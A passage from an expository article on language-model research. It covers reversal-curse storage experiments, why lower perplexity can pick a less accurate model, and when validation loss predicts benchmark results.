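Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. Another possible explanation is that once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can check whether "Oasis" leads to "Boardwalk", which is the direction it learned. It could then choose correctly without having stored the association in reverse.

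The experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues on smaller models, mentioned earlier, favour separate storage. The researchers taught models new facts in one direction and tested them in the other, after showing them other facts in both. Ordinary next-token training gave almost no correct reverse answers. Two kinds of training with hidden words did much better:

| Dataset | Model that reads in both directions | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either, if the first entity is never hidden |
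|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The left-to-right model saw each fact with words missing, followed by the complete fact, and learned to predict the complete version.

If a model stored a fact once for use in both directions, its internal activations for the two directions should be similar. Across 20 facts, they were far apart. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell, from the difference in activations between two facts, whether one was the reverse of the other. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. In the model that reads both ways, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. A nonlinear link between the two directions remains possible, and nobody has repeated these measurements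 on models as large as GPT-5.

### When lower perplexity picks the less accurate model

Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this for a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence $c$. If a fraction $r$ of its choices are right, its mean loss is

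$$L = -r\ln c - (1-r)\ln(1-c)$$

Three invented models show how the ranking can go wrong:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Mean loss | Mean loss if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Model A has the lowest loss and therefore the lowest perplexity, although it is the least accurate. Model B is overconfident, so its loss on each mistake is 4.6 nats. At 99% confidence, it would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match model A's loss. Model C is usually right but assigns too little probability to its answers.

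The last column shows that the ranking would be correct if each model's confidence matched its accuracy. An evaluator with some labelled examples can adjust the confidence to match before comparing losses, but the adjustment may fail on a different kind of data.

Veličković and colleagues also prove a more general result about copying strings of zeros and ones. It concerns transformers that read left to right and use common types of position signal, including rotary position embedding. The argument runs as follows:

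1. Suppose that a model confidently and correctly copies every beginning of some infinitely long string, always choosing the more probable bit.
2. An earlier theorem shows that, in a long enough input, changing a single bit hardly changes the model's predictions.
3. The model therefore copies the altered string as if it were the original and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. The loss on that bit is large but limited, because the proof assumes a minimum probability. Averaged over a long string, it almost disappears.

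If a model gives each original bit a probability of 0.999, one wrong bit in 1,000 raises the mean loss from 0.001 to about 0.008 nats, so the perplexity is only 1.008 even though the copy is wrong. The theorem proves that such strings exist but not that they are common. Its loss is also unusual because the model continues from its own output instead of the correct text. Tests on Gemma 3 4B showed the predicted trend, though the results were noisy.

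To look for wrong rankings in practice, the researchers saved a transformer every 100 steps while it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On new strings as short as those in training (up to 16 bits), lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate saved version had one of the highest losses. This is a single artificial task, and transformers are known to do poorly on it with longer strings, but it shows that a reliable ranking on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

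### When loss predicts benchmark results

Loss can nevertheless predict benchmark results well when the models share their training data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from a single collection. They trained some on each document once, some on the same documents many times, and some on paraphrases as well. When they plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks against validation loss, all the models fell on one curve, so a model that reached a given loss by repeating its data did as well as one that reached it with new text.

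The models were too small to do much better than chance on harder tests such as GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), so Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer instead. This loss also followed a single curve. The result shows that one loss predicts another, but it doesn't show that loss predicts how many problems a model can solve.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined over 6,000 saved versions of models and found that the training data largely determined how loss on one text related to loss on another. Model size, tokenizer and context length made little difference. Even a transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. For their experiments in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt a stronger assumption from earlier work, that models trained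 on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity.

When models are trained on different data, the choice of validation text can decide which one looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance, but when it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text reversed which group looked better.

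The same paper re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, accuracy was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse at some point. This is compatible with the finding that equal losses go with equal capabilities, because models with the same loss can score the same even when a lower loss doesn't bring a better score. For example, two models with a loss of 2.5 might both score 40% on a task, while two with a loss of 2.4 might both score 35%. Averaging several benchmarks, as Qin and colleagues did, can also hide irregular results on individual ones.

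The relationship between loss and benchmark scores also depends on the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA scores varied irregularly with loss in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but did show one across a wider range of losses.

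Inferring equal capability from equal loss may also require that the models generate text in the same order. The two models in each of Apple's pairs had the same training data and nearly the same loss, but their HellaSwag scores differed by 15 to 22 points. The evidence that equal loss means equal capability comes from models that process text in the same direction.

Averaging the loss may be part of the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the mean validation loss with the losses on individual tokens and combines them with a model's earlier benchmark scores. A neural network trained on these inputs predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard curves. The earlier scores also contributed to the improvement, so these figures do not show how much came from the token losses.
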